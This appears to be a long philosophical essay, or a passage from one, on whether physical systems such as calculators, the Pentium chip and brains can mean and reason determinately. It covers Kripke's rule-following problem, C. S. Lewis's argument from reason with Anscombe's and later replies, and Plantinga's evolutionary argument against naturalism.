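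His first answer seems to treat an argument and the person who gives it as the same thing. A short inference can be valid even if the person making it would get confused by a longer one. The second answer is better. It shows that the critic means something definite by "addition", but it doesn't show that only an immaterial process could make this possible.

Kripke's sceptic also began with a person rather than a machine. Your past answers don't rule out that you meant quus. Thinking the words "I mean plus, not quus" wouldn't rule it out either, because the sceptic could ask what you meant by them. Feser accepts this, since he regards words going through the mind as material and argues that only the grasp of abstract concepts is immaterial. But an immaterial mind has also done only a limited number of sums, and calling it immaterial doesn't explain how it came to mean plus. Ross can insist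 that we simply know we add, but a naturalist can agree and still doubt that this knowledge shows what adding consists in.

Kripke's book considers a third possibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls the "sceptical solution". Roughly, no fact about you alone makes it true that you mean plus, but other people are entitled to say you do as long as your answers agree with theirs. On this view, human thought is no more determinate than a machine's operations when we consider either in isolation, yet people carry on doing mathematics. Kripke presented this as his impression of Wittgenstein's solution, without clearly endorsing it.

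### Design, and Searle on derived meaning

Popper's interactionist asked what a computer falls short of when it fails. For the Pentium, the obvious answer is what its makers and users wanted. Intel's engineers set out to build a chip that divides to an agreed standard of accuracy, and customers bought it expecting that accuracy. Suppes (2007), in *Causality and Computation*, sees nothing mysterious in this. He says norms for computing relate to actual computing as other norms relate to other activities, such as training pilots. They require the right result without specifying the steps, so the 486 and the Pentium could meet the same norm by different methods.

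Appealing to the engineers' intentions works for chips, but it doesn't explain what makes those intentions about division and not pentivision. Adding a designer for the engineers doesn't help much. Feser argues that if God programmed our brains, our thoughts would have meaning only for God.

If design sets the standard, a calculator's meaning is derived entirely from people. The American philosopher John Searle is the best-known defender of that view. In "Is the Brain a Digital Computer?" (1990), he argued that even being a 0 or a 1 is not a physical property, since a voltage counts as a 0 or a 1 only when someone treats it that way.

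The four-column adder illustrates his point, because whether it adds correctly depends on how its voltages are read. For 7 + 5, its inputs are 0111 and 0101, and its output with the last carry in front is 01100. Suppose someone reads a low voltage as 1 and a high voltage as 0. The inputs become 1000 and 1010, or 8 and 10, and the output becomes 10011, or 19. Under this reading, the circuit always gives one more than the sum, because the low voltage on the first carry wire now counts as a 1.

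The output still depends on the right answer under either interpretation, as it did with the thermometer's scrambled scale. Searle's argument doesn't support Ross, because Searle thought that brains are physical and produce original meaning through their biology, though he never fully explained how.

### Mechanism

Another naturalist answer is that the best account of how a machine works sets the standard. Coe used only the Pentium's wrong answers, without a circuit diagram, to work out that it was dividing in base 4, build a simulation and identify the bad cells. Most of the circuitry makes sense only as a divider, because it multiplies d by a digit, subtracts, and shifts the result two places. The limit on p explains why nearly every cell in use holds the digit it does. The same explanation shows that the five zeros are mistakes, and an engineer who found the chip in the Gobi desert could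 work this out without knowing anything about Intel.

David Chalmers supports part of this in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* He argues that a physical system implements a program only if its causal structure matches the program's, including what the system would have done in states it never enters. This condition is demanding enough that a rock does not implement every program. If he is right, a calculator's users don't determine which computation it carries out, even if they decide that its digits stand for dollars or miles.

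But we can't always tell an error from an intended exception by studying the mechanism alone. Halfhill compares the Pentium's table to the one at the back of an American tax form. If the tax for one range of incomes were listed as zero, it might be a misprint or an exemption that Congress had voted for, and studying the table wouldn't show which. A reader of Feser's post gives the example of a fuse, which is designed to melt, although a melted wire in most devices is a breakdown.

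Burgess mentions a more ambitious defence, based on the work of the philosopher David Lewis. On this view, some functions are more natural than others, just as a crystal splits more naturally along some planes than others, so a machine or person whose answers roughly fit both addition and quaddition is adding. Burgess says he can only respond with an "incredulous stare". The idea fits how scientists choose between explanations, but anyone who accepts it must also accept that addition is objectively more natural than quaddition.

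### Selected function

The philosopher Ruth Millikan bases the standard on a history of selection. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she argues, roughly, that a thing's function is what its ancestors did that explains why things of its kind exist now. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is a heart's function, and a heart that stops has failed to perform it even though nobody designed the heart.

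Burgess would object that Darwinians can say the heart pumps blood but not that it is *for* pumping blood. He thinks only an artificial heart has a purpose in that sense. Millikan can grant that no one intended the natural heart to pump. Her definition still distinguishes hearts that work from hearts that fail, which is all a standard of error has to do.

Feser reports a more serious objection from the philosopher Jeff Buechner. Buechner argues that for any program natural selection might have given us, there is another with equal survival value, so selection can't have settled on one of them. Millikan discusses a similar case in "Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox" (1990). A male hoverfly intercepts passing females by turning through an angle that depends on how fast the image moves across his eye. Suppose that none of his ancestors ever met an image moving at one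 particular speed. Their behaviour then fitted both this simple rule and one with an extra clause, to stay put at that speed. Millikan answers that the simple rule explains how they caught females and so left descendants, and the extra clause adds nothing to that explanation.

This seems a good reply for hoverflies. It is less clear that it works for addition, since no one's ancestors survived by adding very large numbers. A naturalist therefore has to explain how people who learn arithmetic acquire standards for sums that neither they nor their ancestors have tried.

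Selection can apply to the Pentium too. Intel kept making copies of the chip because it divided, so by Millikan's standard its function was to divide. The five zeros were copied too, but they didn't help explain why anyone wanted the chip. But the copying depended on what people wanted, so a calculator's meaning would still be at least partly derived. On Millikan's theory, a brain state could have original meaning because the selection behind it didn't depend on anyone's intentions.

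## A person whose reasoning is also a brain process

Unlike a processor, a person who gets a division right can often give reasons why the answer is right. The argument from reason concerns whether she can also hold the answer *because* of those reasons if everything in her brain happens by physical law. C. S. Lewis, an Oxford literary scholar and Christian writer, gave the argument its best-known form in *Miracles* (1947), where he wanted to refute naturalism before defending the possibility of miracles.

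### Lewis's rule

Lewis started from ordinary practice. If a sober man tells you that the house is full of snakes, you look for them. If you know that he has delirium tremens, which heavy drinkers can get when they stop drinking, you don't bother. Lewis generalised from cases like this to a rule, which Smilde (2011) quotes in *What Lewis really did to Miracles*: a thought is not valid if irrational causes can fully explain it. The argument then runs:

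1. No thought is valid if irrational causes fully explain it.
2. If naturalism is true, irrational causes fully explain every thought, because nature as a whole does not reason.
3. So if naturalism is true, no thought is valid, including any argument for naturalism.

Lewis said that naturalism would be "a proof that there are no such things as proofs". His argument resembles Haldane's, but it relies more on the idea of a full explanation. If delirium completely explains a man's belief in snakes, evidence of snakes played no part in it. Lewis thought that if naturalism were true, chemistry would explain everyone else's beliefs just as completely, and evidence would play no part in them either.

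### Anscombe's reply

Elizabeth Anscombe, a 28-year-old philosopher who had studied with Ludwig Wittgenstein, replied at Oxford's Socratic Club on 2 February 1948. She was a devout Catholic and not a naturalist, but she thought the argument was bad.

Her first criticism was that Lewis had confused irrational causes with non-rational ones. Delirium is an irrational cause because it makes people believe unreasonable things. The firing of a neuron is non-rational, as rain is, and we can't infer from delirium that non-rational causes in general mislead us. *C.S. Lewis's Argument against Naturalism, part 5* (2013), a blog post that goes through her criticisms in turn, accepts this one. It adds that we distrust the causes in Lewis's examples only because we have observed them producing unreliable beliefs. We know that delirious people report snakes that aren't there, but nobody has found that brain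 processes in general produce unreliable beliefs.

She also asked what Lewis meant by "valid". We test an argument's validity by checking whether its conclusion follows from its premises, and a fever in the author doesn't make a proof invalid. Once we know that the conclusion follows, Lewis's doubt becomes "a question about the validity of valid reasoning". Lewis accepted both criticisms in a note published with her paper, and wrote that "veridical" would have been a better word. But her point about validity applies to arguments, and a person can accept a valid argument's conclusion for other reasons, just as the faulty typewriter could print a valid proof by luck.

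Her third criticism was that people can use "why" to ask for different things. "Why does she think it rained?" may be a request for her evidence, for the events in her brain, or for something in her past that makes her quick to expect rain. A complete answer to one of these questions need not rule out an answer to another. *The Argument from Reason Revisited* (Taliaferro, 2025) quotes Anscombe's conclusion that if a man's reasons are good and genuinely his, his thought is rational whatever anyone says about its causes.

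The difficult part is "genuinely his". Suppose someone sees a wet street and believes it rained, but only because her horoscope predicted rain. She has a good reason for her belief, but that isn't why she believes it. If she differs from an ordinary observer because the wet street didn't influence her belief, then the causes of a belief matter after all.

### The 1960 revision

Lewis rewrote most of the chapter for a new edition in 1960. He changed "irrational" to "non-rational" and distinguished two senses of "because". "Grandfather is ill because he ate lobster yesterday" gives a cause of the illness, while "Grandfather must be ill because he hasn't got up yet" gives a ground, or reason, for believing he is ill. If naturalism is true, earlier events cause every belief, but a rational belief also needs a ground. Lewis asked what the existence of a ground has to do with anyone actually coming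 to hold the belief.

A ground for a belief doesn't produce that belief unless someone notices it. Lewis therefore said that one thought can cause another when the thinker *sees* that the first is a ground for the second. He held that such an act of knowing must depend on the truth that is known, and he thought this dependence was impossible in a purely natural world.

*The Second Edition of Miracles* (2013) quotes C. S. Lewis's comparison with hearing. A ringing in your ears isn't hearing if something other than a noise outside, such as a bad cold, fully explains it. The ringing isn't truth-sensitive, because it would be the same in a silent room. But hearing is also a physical process. When a bell rings, air moves the eardrum and signals travel along a nerve, and a full physical explanation of what you hear includes the bell. So a physical explanation need not leave out the thing known.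 The comparison works less well for logic, because a logical ground does not produce a physical signal as a bell does.

In 1981, Anscombe wrote that Lewis's new chapter was much better than the old one. She still criticised a good deal of it, and noted that he had not explored his idea of an act of knowing determined solely by what it knows. But she didn't think anyone had answered his question about how grounds connect with the occurrence of a belief.

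Smilde uses a distinction from Reppert to describe the change. In 1947 Lewis argued that naturalism leads to scepticism, whereas in 1960 he assumed that people reason and asked what best explains this. The later version is harder to dismiss, because a naturalist who argues with Lewis already agrees that people reason.

### One inference, explained twice

A woman opens her curtains at seven, sees that the street is wet and concludes that it rained overnight. Her reasoning isn't deductively valid, since a burst main could have wet the street, but it is still good reasoning. Suppose that it rains on 30% of nights, that the street is wet after 98% of rainy nights, and that it is wet after 5% of dry ones. The probability of rain, given a wet street, is then

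0.3 × 0.98 / (0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.294 / 0.329, or about 89%.

She doesn't do this calculation, but she knows roughly that rain wets streets and that little else does. That is the explanation by grounds.

The other explanation starts with the light reaching her retinas, which has a different pattern because wet tarmac reflects the street lamps more sharply than dry tarmac. Signals pass along the optic nerves to the visual cortex, and activity spreads from there through connections that earlier wet mornings have strengthened. The result is a brain state that will make her pick up an umbrella on her way out. Neuroscientists can't yet trace a belief like this from neuron to neuron, but a naturalist thinks a complete account of this kind exists.

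The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen, an Anglican who rejects naturalism, denies that Lewis has shown any conflict between the two. In a 2011 paper that appeared in Polish translation as van Inwagen (2019), *Argument C. S. Lewisa przeciwko naturalizmowi*, he considers three answers to the question of why someone believes that the Earth is round:

- The edge of the Earth's shadow on the moon is always an arc of a circle, and only a sphere casts such a shadow from every angle.
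- The person's parents and teachers drummed it into him.
- The state of the universe long ago, together with the laws of physics, made it inevitable that he would believe this now.

The second answer may well rule out the first, because it suggests that he never considered the evidence. But naturalism (with deterministic laws, which van Inwagen assumes for the sake of argument) implies only that every belief has an explanation of the third kind. A distant cause can work through nearer ones, as when a husband's jealousy kills his wife by leading him to put arsenic in the sugar. Similarly, the early universe could have caused the woman's belief about rain by causing her to see the wet street and to know what rain does.

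Van Inwagen compares himself to a defence lawyer, who only has to show that the prosecution hasn't proved its case. He assumes that a physical thing can have beliefs, as Lewis did at least for the sake of argument. He also assumes that one belief can cause another without making it irrational. This seems enough to answer Lewis's claim that the two explanations exclude each other, but it doesn't explain how a brain state comes to be a belief about rain.

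### Would she have believed it anyway?

William Hasker, who compared computers to television sets, has a version of the argument that doesn't depend on the word "explain". It targets the causal closure of the physical, the view that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical one. A common way to put it is as a counterfactual:

1. If the physical is closed, earlier physical events settle what happens in a person's brain.
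2. Whether her reasons are good is not a physical matter, so it plays no part in settling this.
3. So she would have reached the same belief whether or not her reasons were good.
4. Someone who would have reached a belief whether or not her reasons were good does not hold it because of them.

Step 4 resembles Nozick's condition that a person would not hold a belief if it were false, but it concerns reasons. It is plausible enough, and it explains what is wrong with the woman who relies on her horoscope. Whether step 3 is true depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine her reasons being worse.

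Suppose a cleaning lorry had begun spraying the street most mornings, so that it was wet after 90% of dry nights. The probability of rain, given a wet street, would fall to 0.294 / (0.294 + 0.63), or about 32%, barely higher than before she looked. If she had known about the lorry, she would have learned about it by seeing it, hearing it or talking to a neighbour, any of which would have changed her brain. The same wet street would then probably have made her think of the lorry. So step 3 is false on this reading, even if physical causes determined everything.

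A defender of step 3 could insist on holding her brain exactly as it was. We would then have to imagine a woman who knows about the lorry but whose brain is exactly like that of a woman who doesn't. This is impossible if her knowledge consists in a state of her brain. It is like asking what the adding machine would have printed if someone had keyed in 6 instead of 5 while every wheel stayed where it was.

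On another reading, step 3 is true but harmless. If the lorry had started its rounds without her knowledge, she would still have concluded that it had rained, although a wet street was no longer good evidence of rain. An immaterial mind with the same information would have made the same mistake.

Deductive reasons need a different test, because a valid form of argument could not have been invalid. As with arithmetic, we can vary the question instead. Many people accept this argument:

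> All roses are flowers. Some flowers fade quickly. So some roses fade quickly.

The argument about flowers is invalid, since the flowers that fade quickly might all be poppies. Few people would accept "All cats are animals. Some animals lay eggs. So some cats lay eggs", which has the same form. In these cases, people respond to whether the conclusion sounds true, not whether it follows. Someone who has studied logic judges a wider range of arguments correctly. We can therefore partly test how far a person's beliefs depend on good reasons, and the answer varies from person to person.

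Hasker's argument has more force against a naturalist who thinks that thoughts merely accompany brain states. On that view, we can imagine every neuron firing as before with different thoughts or none, and the woman still picking up her umbrella. So the argument gives naturalists a good reason to say that thoughts are brain states or consist in them, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to say so.

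### Davidson on reasons as causes

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that reasons are a kind of cause. He opposed followers of Wittgenstein, who held that explaining an action by reasons is quite different from giving its cause. Davidson pointed out that someone can have a reason to do something and do it, yet not do it *for* that reason. He thought the best account of the difference was that when someone acts for a reason, the reason causes the action.

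This also explains what Anscombe's "genuinely his" seems to require. The woman with the horoscope and the ordinary observer both see the wet street, but only the observer's belief that it rained is caused by seeing it.

Causation isn't quite enough, as Davidson later showed with a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber realises that he could save himself by letting go, and this thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire to be rid of the weight caused the fall, but he didn't let go for that reason. Davidson doubted that anyone could say exactly which causal route is right. For beliefs, part of the answer may be that the right route responds to changes in the evidence. By contrast, the climber's nerves could have made him let go just as easily if letting go would have killed them both.

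Davidson held that one event can have both a mental and a physical description, and that it causes the same things however we describe it. If one newspaper reports a hurricane on page 5 and another reports the resulting catastrophe on page 13, then the event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, but the page number had no part in causing it. Critics such as Jaegwon Kim worried that, in Davidson's account, a belief's content is as causally irrelevant as the page number. Only the belief's physical properties seem to affect what it causes, as with a coin in a vending machine.

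Moving the report to page 6 would not have changed what happened, whereas a woman with a belief about a cleaning lorry would have behaved differently. But the fact that behaviour depends on a belief's content in this way doesn't prove that the content is a cause. When a car drives past on a sunny day, its shadow falls beside one lamp post and then beside the next. If the first shadow had been further from the kerb, the second probably would have been too, but the car and the sun cast both shadows, and neither shadow caused the other. A critic can say that contents follow one another in the same way, while neurons do the causing.

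So the woman's belief can depend on her evidence, which is enough for truth-sensitivity, even if the belief's content has no causal role. It is harder to settle whether she holds the belief because reasons support it. Dretske, for example, tries to give content a causal role by arguing that what a state indicated in the past explains why it now has the effects it does.

### Oppy and Taliaferro

Two recent papers disagree about whether naturalists can give mental content a role in reasoning. In *Anti-Naturalistic Arguments from Reason*, Oppy (2022) replies to Lewis, Reppert and Hasker using identity theory, which holds that mental states are neural states. He accepts Reppert's premise that nobody rationally infers a belief if non-rational causes fully explain it, but rejects the next premise, that naturalism implies such an explanation for every belief. If the woman's rational beliefs are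 states of her brain, a full account of the causes in her brain includes those beliefs.

Oppy also points out that rational thoughts have some non-rational causes on anyone's view. A tree in his garden sometimes causes him to think that there is a tree there, and the tree isn't rational. This shows that Lewis can't require every cause of a rational thought to be rational, even with the revised wording.

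Hasker also complains, in a passage Oppy quotes, that naturalists need a principle that brain states which help survival tend to go with accurate representations of the world, and that this principle "amounts to a pre-established harmony". Oppy gives the reply that Carrier cites, that mental states and brain states are identical, so nothing has to match them up. The match between beliefs and the world still needs an explanation, and Oppy looks for it in evolution. A frog's neural states, for example, represent flies accurately enough that it tends to flick out its tongue when there is something to eat. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga's evolutionary argument challenges such explanations.

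Hasker objects that Kim's theory lets mental states act only through their physical properties. Oppy says this objection doesn't apply to his own view, because he holds that what neural states represent is relevant to explaining behaviour. The frog example doesn't settle whether he is right, since someone could explain each flick by describing the frog's neurons without saying what they represent. Oppy needs something like Dretske's account to show what such an explanation leaves out.

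Taliaferro thinks that content would have no role if the physical were causally closed. His model is Plato's *Phaedo*, in which Socrates, in prison, mocks the idea that he is sitting there because of his bones and sinews. Socrates says they are necessary, but the real causes are that the Athenians decided to condemn him and that he judged it best to stay. Taliaferro also gives the example of someone who says "6" after working out that it is the smallest perfect number (a number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, here 1 + 2 + 3). The reasoning is part of why the person says "6". Against Anscombe, he says that a causal explanation without the reasoning would lack its central element.

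Taliaferro seems right about Anscombe, for much the same reason as Davidson. But an identity theorist can agree and count the reasoning among the causes. Taliaferro therefore needs his separate argument against the identity theory, that someone could know everything about a person's brain without knowing that person's thoughts. This doesn't show that thoughts and brain states are distinct, because you can know a man as your neighbour without knowing that he is also the masked robber. Taliaferro anticipates this example, replying that you could follow the robber until he takes off his mask, whereas no search of a brain will reveal thinking. He is right that correlating thoughts with brain states doesn't prove they are identical, but failing to see thinking in a brain doesn't disprove it, since we wouldn't expect a thought to look from outside as it seems to the person having it.

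Van Inwagen objects to arguments of this kind because principles of logic are abstract, and abstract things don't influence anything. Taliaferro grants that the fact about 6 has no causal power, but says the cause is the person's *grasp* of it. A naturalist can accept this and add that grasping the fact is something brains do.

Taliaferro admits his argument won't persuade people who distrust how reasoning seems from the inside. He also allows that it might not refute a naturalism on which reasoning persons emerge from matter but aren't reducible to it. That makes his target narrower than Lewis's. His argument is strongest against naturalists such as Alex Rosenberg, who says we are wrong to think that our conscious thoughts cause our behaviour.

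Swinburne (2019) argues against this position. Any evidence that mental events never cause physical ones, he says, must come from past perceptions or from what other scientists say they perceived. These are evidence only if the perceptions, or the scientists' intentions to report them, affected someone's brain. This is a good argument against people who deny that mental events cause physical ones. Swinburne extends it to causal closure in general, but Oppy can reply that a perception affects the brain because it is itself a brain event.

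### Does determinism defeat itself?

Other philosophers have tried to refute determinism in a similar way without making claims about neurons. James Jordan's "Determinism's Dilemma" (1969) is a well-developed example. Boyle, Grisez and Tollefsen (1972) report in *Determinism, Freedom, and Self-Referential Arguments* that Jordan accepts that rational judgments have necessary causal conditions but denies that they have sufficient ones. He argues that if determinism is true, earlier conditions settle both what people believe and what they count as good evidence, and these conditions have "no assured congruence" with the merits of the beliefs. He concludes that a determinist who happened to be right could never find this out.

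Boyle and colleagues oppose determinism, but they think Jordan's argument assumes what it should prove. They cite the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, who said that such arguments confuse causing a belief with forcing it on someone. A determinist's awareness of the evidence may cause his belief. Grünbaum added that if nothing definite caused our beliefs, we would have no reason to trust them over others picked arbitrarily. A. J. Ayer, like Haldane in 1954, pointed to calculating machines. Jordan answered that people build these machines to meet logical standards, and that people couldn't recognise their own mistakes if causes determined them in the same way.

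Jordan's reply raises a fair question about how anyone can know that the causes of our beliefs tend to produce true ones. A determinist can't settle it just by replying that his opponent's beliefs are determined too, because, as David Wiggins pointed out, everyone's beliefs might be equally tainted. But determinism doesn't imply that people can't recognise their mistakes. The dry roofs can cause the woman at the window to notice that they are dry and change her mind.

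Boyle and colleagues offer a different argument:

1. A determinist says that we ought to prefer determinism because it explains the experience of choosing more simply than real free choice does.
2. This appeals to a norm, that we should not complicate explanations needlessly.
3. If earlier conditions determine every use of "ought", the determinist's "ought" and his opponent's are both just effects, and neither rules out the other's position.
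4. So if the determinist's norm does rule out the other position, it must be one that people are able to follow or ignore by free choice.

The argument's conclusion is only that someone *can* choose freely, not that anyone ever has. In *Two Recent Self-Referential Arguments*, Smith objects to a later version on the grounds that a determinist can reject free choice because he thinks it is false or poorly supported, without claiming that belief in it breaks a norm of rationality.

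Step 3 is also weak because two statements can both have causes without being equally well supported. If a good adder gives 12 for 7 + 5 and a faulty one gives 8, causes determined both answers, but only one is correct. Boyle and colleagues would ask the determinist what makes one position superior, then ask for a defense of that standard, and so on without end. But a believer in free choice faces the same demand, since freely choosing a standard doesn't make it a good one.

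Patricia Churchland's "Is Determinism Self-Refuting?" (1981) criticises the neuroscientist John Eccles, who claimed that if determinism were true, arguing for it would be merely an automatic response of the nervous system. In a passage that Smith quotes, she replies that determinism implies only that "our reasoning and our reasoned behaviour is causally produced". She compares Eccles to a vitalist, someone who thinks living things need a vital spirit. The vitalist might argue that people who deny the spirit refute themselves, because without it they would be dead and unable to argue. This argument assumes that only a vital spirit could explain life, just as Eccles assumes that only something undetermined could reason.

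The comparison shows why Eccles's argument fails, but by then biologists had explained a great deal about life without a vital spirit, and nobody had explained reasoning to the same degree. Smith agrees with Churchland's criticism of Eccles but objects to her claim that Eccles's side must hold that acting for a reason is uncaused. According to Smith, they can accept that free actions have causes, as long as those causes are not sufficient to produce them. Popper published a short reply to Churchland in 1983. In *The Self and Its Brain*, he had claimed only that materialists can't support their view by rational argument.

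Chevarie-Cossette (2019), in *Self-Defeating Beliefs and Misleading Reasons*, argues that if we know a theory is either false or unsupported by reasons, we have no reason to believe it. He compares it to a pub beer that you know is either tepid or weak, and so not worth drinking either way. If he is right, opponents of determinism or physicalism can undercut either theory without showing that it is false, as long as they can show that nobody has a reason to believe it if it is true.

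Lewis, Jordan and Eccles tried to establish that reasons would disappear if physical or determining causes produced every belief. Chevarie-Cossette's principle doesn't help to establish this, because it requires us to know it already. Someone who thinks that seeing a wet street can be both a brain event and a reason to believe that it rained will deny that we know this.

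## A brain shaped by natural selection

The adder gets its sums right because a designer got eight cases right and then repeated them. On the naturalist's account, nobody designed the brain, so natural selection has to help explain why human beliefs match the facts. Taylor doubted that it could, and Charles Darwin had a similar worry. In an 1881 letter, he wondered whether our convictions can be worth much if our minds developed from those of lower animals, since nobody would "trust in the convictions of a monkey's mind".

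### Plantinga's argument

Alvin Plantinga, the philosopher who replied to Lehrer about Truetemp, turned this worry into an argument against naturalism. He has no quarrel with evolution. His target is the combination of evolution with the view that there is no God or anything like God to guide it. Plantinga, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection favours creatures because of how they behave. It affects their beliefs only if those beliefs are connected with behaviour.
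2. Creatures could behave in ways that help them survive and reproduce even if most of their beliefs were false.
3. So, given naturalism and evolution, the probability that such creatures have reliable faculties is either low or impossible to estimate.
4. On the naturalist's account, we are such creatures. A naturalist who understands this has a reason to stop believing that human faculties are reliable.
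5. All her beliefs come from those faculties, so she has a reason to give up every one of them, including naturalism.

He calls a reason of this kind a defeater. He considers a faculty such as memory or sight reliable if the great majority of the beliefs it produces are true. He also requires some dependence on the facts, because a thermometer stuck at 72 °F isn't reliable even in a city where the temperature is nearly always 72 °F. Cross points out in *On Plantinga on Belief in Naturalism* that the conclusion is that nobody who understands the argument can rationally believe naturalism, not that naturalism is false.

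Plantinga puts rough numbers on step 3, though he calls the idea of an exact calculation laughable. Let R be "their faculties are reliable" and C be "what their beliefs mean helps to cause what they do". Assuming naturalism and evolution throughout,

P(R) = P(R | C) × P(C) + P(R | not C) × P(not C) = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41

The 0.3 matters most. Plantinga thinks that if beliefs are structures in the brain, their meaning probably has no more effect on behavior than the meaning of the soprano's words had on the glass. He considers Dretske's answer one of the most promising but rejects it, partly because it can't distinguish beliefs that are true in exactly the same possible situations. On such a theory, believing that 7 + 5 = 12 would be the same as believing that 13 is prime.

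In a note, he says that the figures can change considerably without much effect on the result. But his formula gives 0.55 if C is as likely as not, and 0.83 for a naturalist who is 90% confident in C. So the result mostly reflects the disagreement about whether content has a causal role.

### Paul and the tiger

Even if beliefs guide behaviour through their content, Plantinga doubts that this makes them mostly true, because behaviour also depends on desires. In his example, a hungry tiger approaches a prehistoric hominid called Paul, who ought to run. Paul might run because he knows that tigers are dangerous and wants to live. But he might also want to be eaten, think that this tiger probably won't eat him, and run off to look for a better one. Or he might want to pet the tiger and believe that running away is the best way to do it. He might also mistake the tiger for the starting signal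 of a 1,600-metre race.

Any of these would save Paul once, but Law (2009), in *New draft Plantinga paper*, objects that it is much harder to find desires that would make up for an unreliable way of forming beliefs. Suppose Paul generally believes that the way to reach something is to run away from it. This works with tigers, provided he wants to pet them. But if he wants berries, he will run away from the bush and go hungry. To eat, he would have to want to avoid food instead. A river is harder still, because he needs to approach it when he is thirsty and keep away when it floods. His desires would have to change with his circumstances to cancel out each mistake.

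Plantinga accepts that false beliefs can more easily produce one useful action than a lifetime of useful actions, but suggests that the false beliefs could be systematic. In *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism* (2000), he imagines a tribe who think that everything is a witch or a demon. They think of an edible plant as a witch that is good to eat, and of a predator as a demon that is likely to eat them. If there are no witches or demons, nearly all their beliefs are false, but they still eat the right plants and avoid the right animals.

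A natural reply is that the tribe's beliefs are still roughly accurate. Plantinga answers that he could make their beliefs stranger. Where we say a thing is red, they might say it has a certain witch attached to it, and then not even the properties they ascribe would be real.

The tribe's beliefs about poisonous plants must differ from their beliefs about edible ones, however strange the scheme, or they will eat the wrong plants. Someone who learned the scheme could use the tribe's remarks to find edible plants, just as someone with a conversion chart could use the thermometer with the scrambled scale. So the example shows that useful beliefs can be false, but not that they can be insensitive to the facts that matter for survival.

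### Selection for behaviour

Plantinga cites Patricia Churchland in support. She wrote that a nervous system's main task is to get the body where it needs to be, and that "Truth, whatever that is, definitely takes the hindmost." He reads her as saying that selection favours true beliefs only so far as they have the right connection with behaviour.

Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, point out that this leaves room for selection to favour truth. If you already know that a storm is coming, you may learn nothing more about tomorrow's rain from the barometer, but it can still be useful to someone who hasn't heard about the storm. Similarly, truth may make no further difference to whether a set of beliefs spreads once we know how the believers behave, but it may make a large difference to how they behave.

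Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose that true beliefs lead to helpful behaviour 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time, and that a trait spreads with a probability of 50% if the behaviour is helpful and 1% if it isn't. The probability that a way of forming beliefs spreads is then

- 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.402 if the beliefs are true
- 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.108 if they are false

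True beliefs do nearly four times as well as false ones, although selection acts only on behaviour. The 80% and 20% figures are assumptions, and the example of Paul is meant to make us doubt them.

Fitelson and Sober also object that Plantinga considers every false belief he can imagine, whereas selection can act only on variants that actually occur. Zebras didn't evolve machine guns to use against lions because no zebra ever had the beginnings of one, not because running away works better. Nunley (2005), in *A Defense of Alvin Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, reports Plantinga's answer that mechanisms producing mostly false beliefs were not much less likely to occur than mechanisms producing mostly true ones, since whenever a true belief is available, so is a false one.

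That seems right about single beliefs but doubtful about the mechanisms that produce them. You can turn a true belief into a false one by adding "not", but an animal can't inherit a visual system that adds "not" to its normal output unless something in its nerves does so. Early light-sensitive cells already responded to shadows, and small changes to them would have produced better or worse detectors, not elaborate beliefs about witches.

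The objection that such a process reaches truth only by luck also confuses how a trait arises with why it spreads. A reply to C. S. Lewis from Internet Infidels (2020) gives the example of a gazelle with a mutation for longer legs. The mutation may be a fluke, but it isn't luck that longer legs make the gazelle faster or that faster gazelles leave more offspring.

### A thousand coin tosses

Naturalists who identify beliefs with brain states, as Oppy does, will say that content obviously affects behaviour. Plantinga replies that the *truth* of the content still makes no difference, because the brain state that makes Paul run would do so whether its content was true or false. So he puts the probability that any given belief is true at about 0.5.

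Plantinga says that if a creature has 1,000 independent beliefs, each with a probability of 1/2 of being true, the chance that at least three-quarters of them are true is less than 10^−58. His arithmetic is correct, since the chance is about 6.7 × 10^−59. For a single faculty that has produced 100 beliefs, he puts the chance below 0.000001, and it is about 0.0000003.

These tiny probabilities depend heavily on the assumption that the beliefs are independent. Suppose instead that a creature's faculties are equally likely to be good, with 95% of their beliefs true, or bad, with 5% true. Each belief still has a 50% chance of being true, but the chance that at least three-quarters of the 1,000 are true is now about one half. This is closer to how faculties work, because thousands of beliefs come from the same pair of eyes, and if the eyes are good, most of those beliefs will be true. But a one-half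 chance of being reliable would still be worrying, so the naturalist also needs to question the 50% figure for a single belief.

Plantinga reaches this conclusion by holding the brain state fixed and imagining that its content is false. But if the state means "there is a tiger here", its content is false only when there is no tiger. Running then wastes Paul's energy and perhaps loses him a meal. The state helped his ancestors because it usually occurred when there was a tiger. If the state means that a tiger is there, it had to be true often enough to be useful. Plantinga therefore has to argue that it may mean something else.

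### Indicators in the body

"Content and Natural Selection" (2011) says that animals need something inside them that varies with food and predators and is connected to their muscles, but that this needn't be a belief. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and guide them down, away from oxygen, which is poisonous to them. Nobody supposes that a bacterium believes anything. Parts of our own bodies register blood pressure and temperature, yet most people have no idea what their blood pressure is at any given moment. So an animal's indicators could be accurate while its beliefs, if it had any, were false.

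In *Against "Sensible" Naturalism* (Internet Infidels, 2007), Plantinga imagines that the first creature to have a belief was an early *C. elegans* worm. A structure in its nervous system helps it behave adaptively and also produces the belief. He sees no more reason to think the belief true than false, because the structure spread through its effects on behaviour, whether or not the belief was true.

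Anyone who gives this answer already accepts that selection can produce states that depend on the facts. The answer to the first of the four questions is yes for the bacterium's magnet, for the same reason as for the thermometer, although no one designed the magnet. Plantinga's doubt is about the third question, whether the state's meaning has anything to do with what it indicates.

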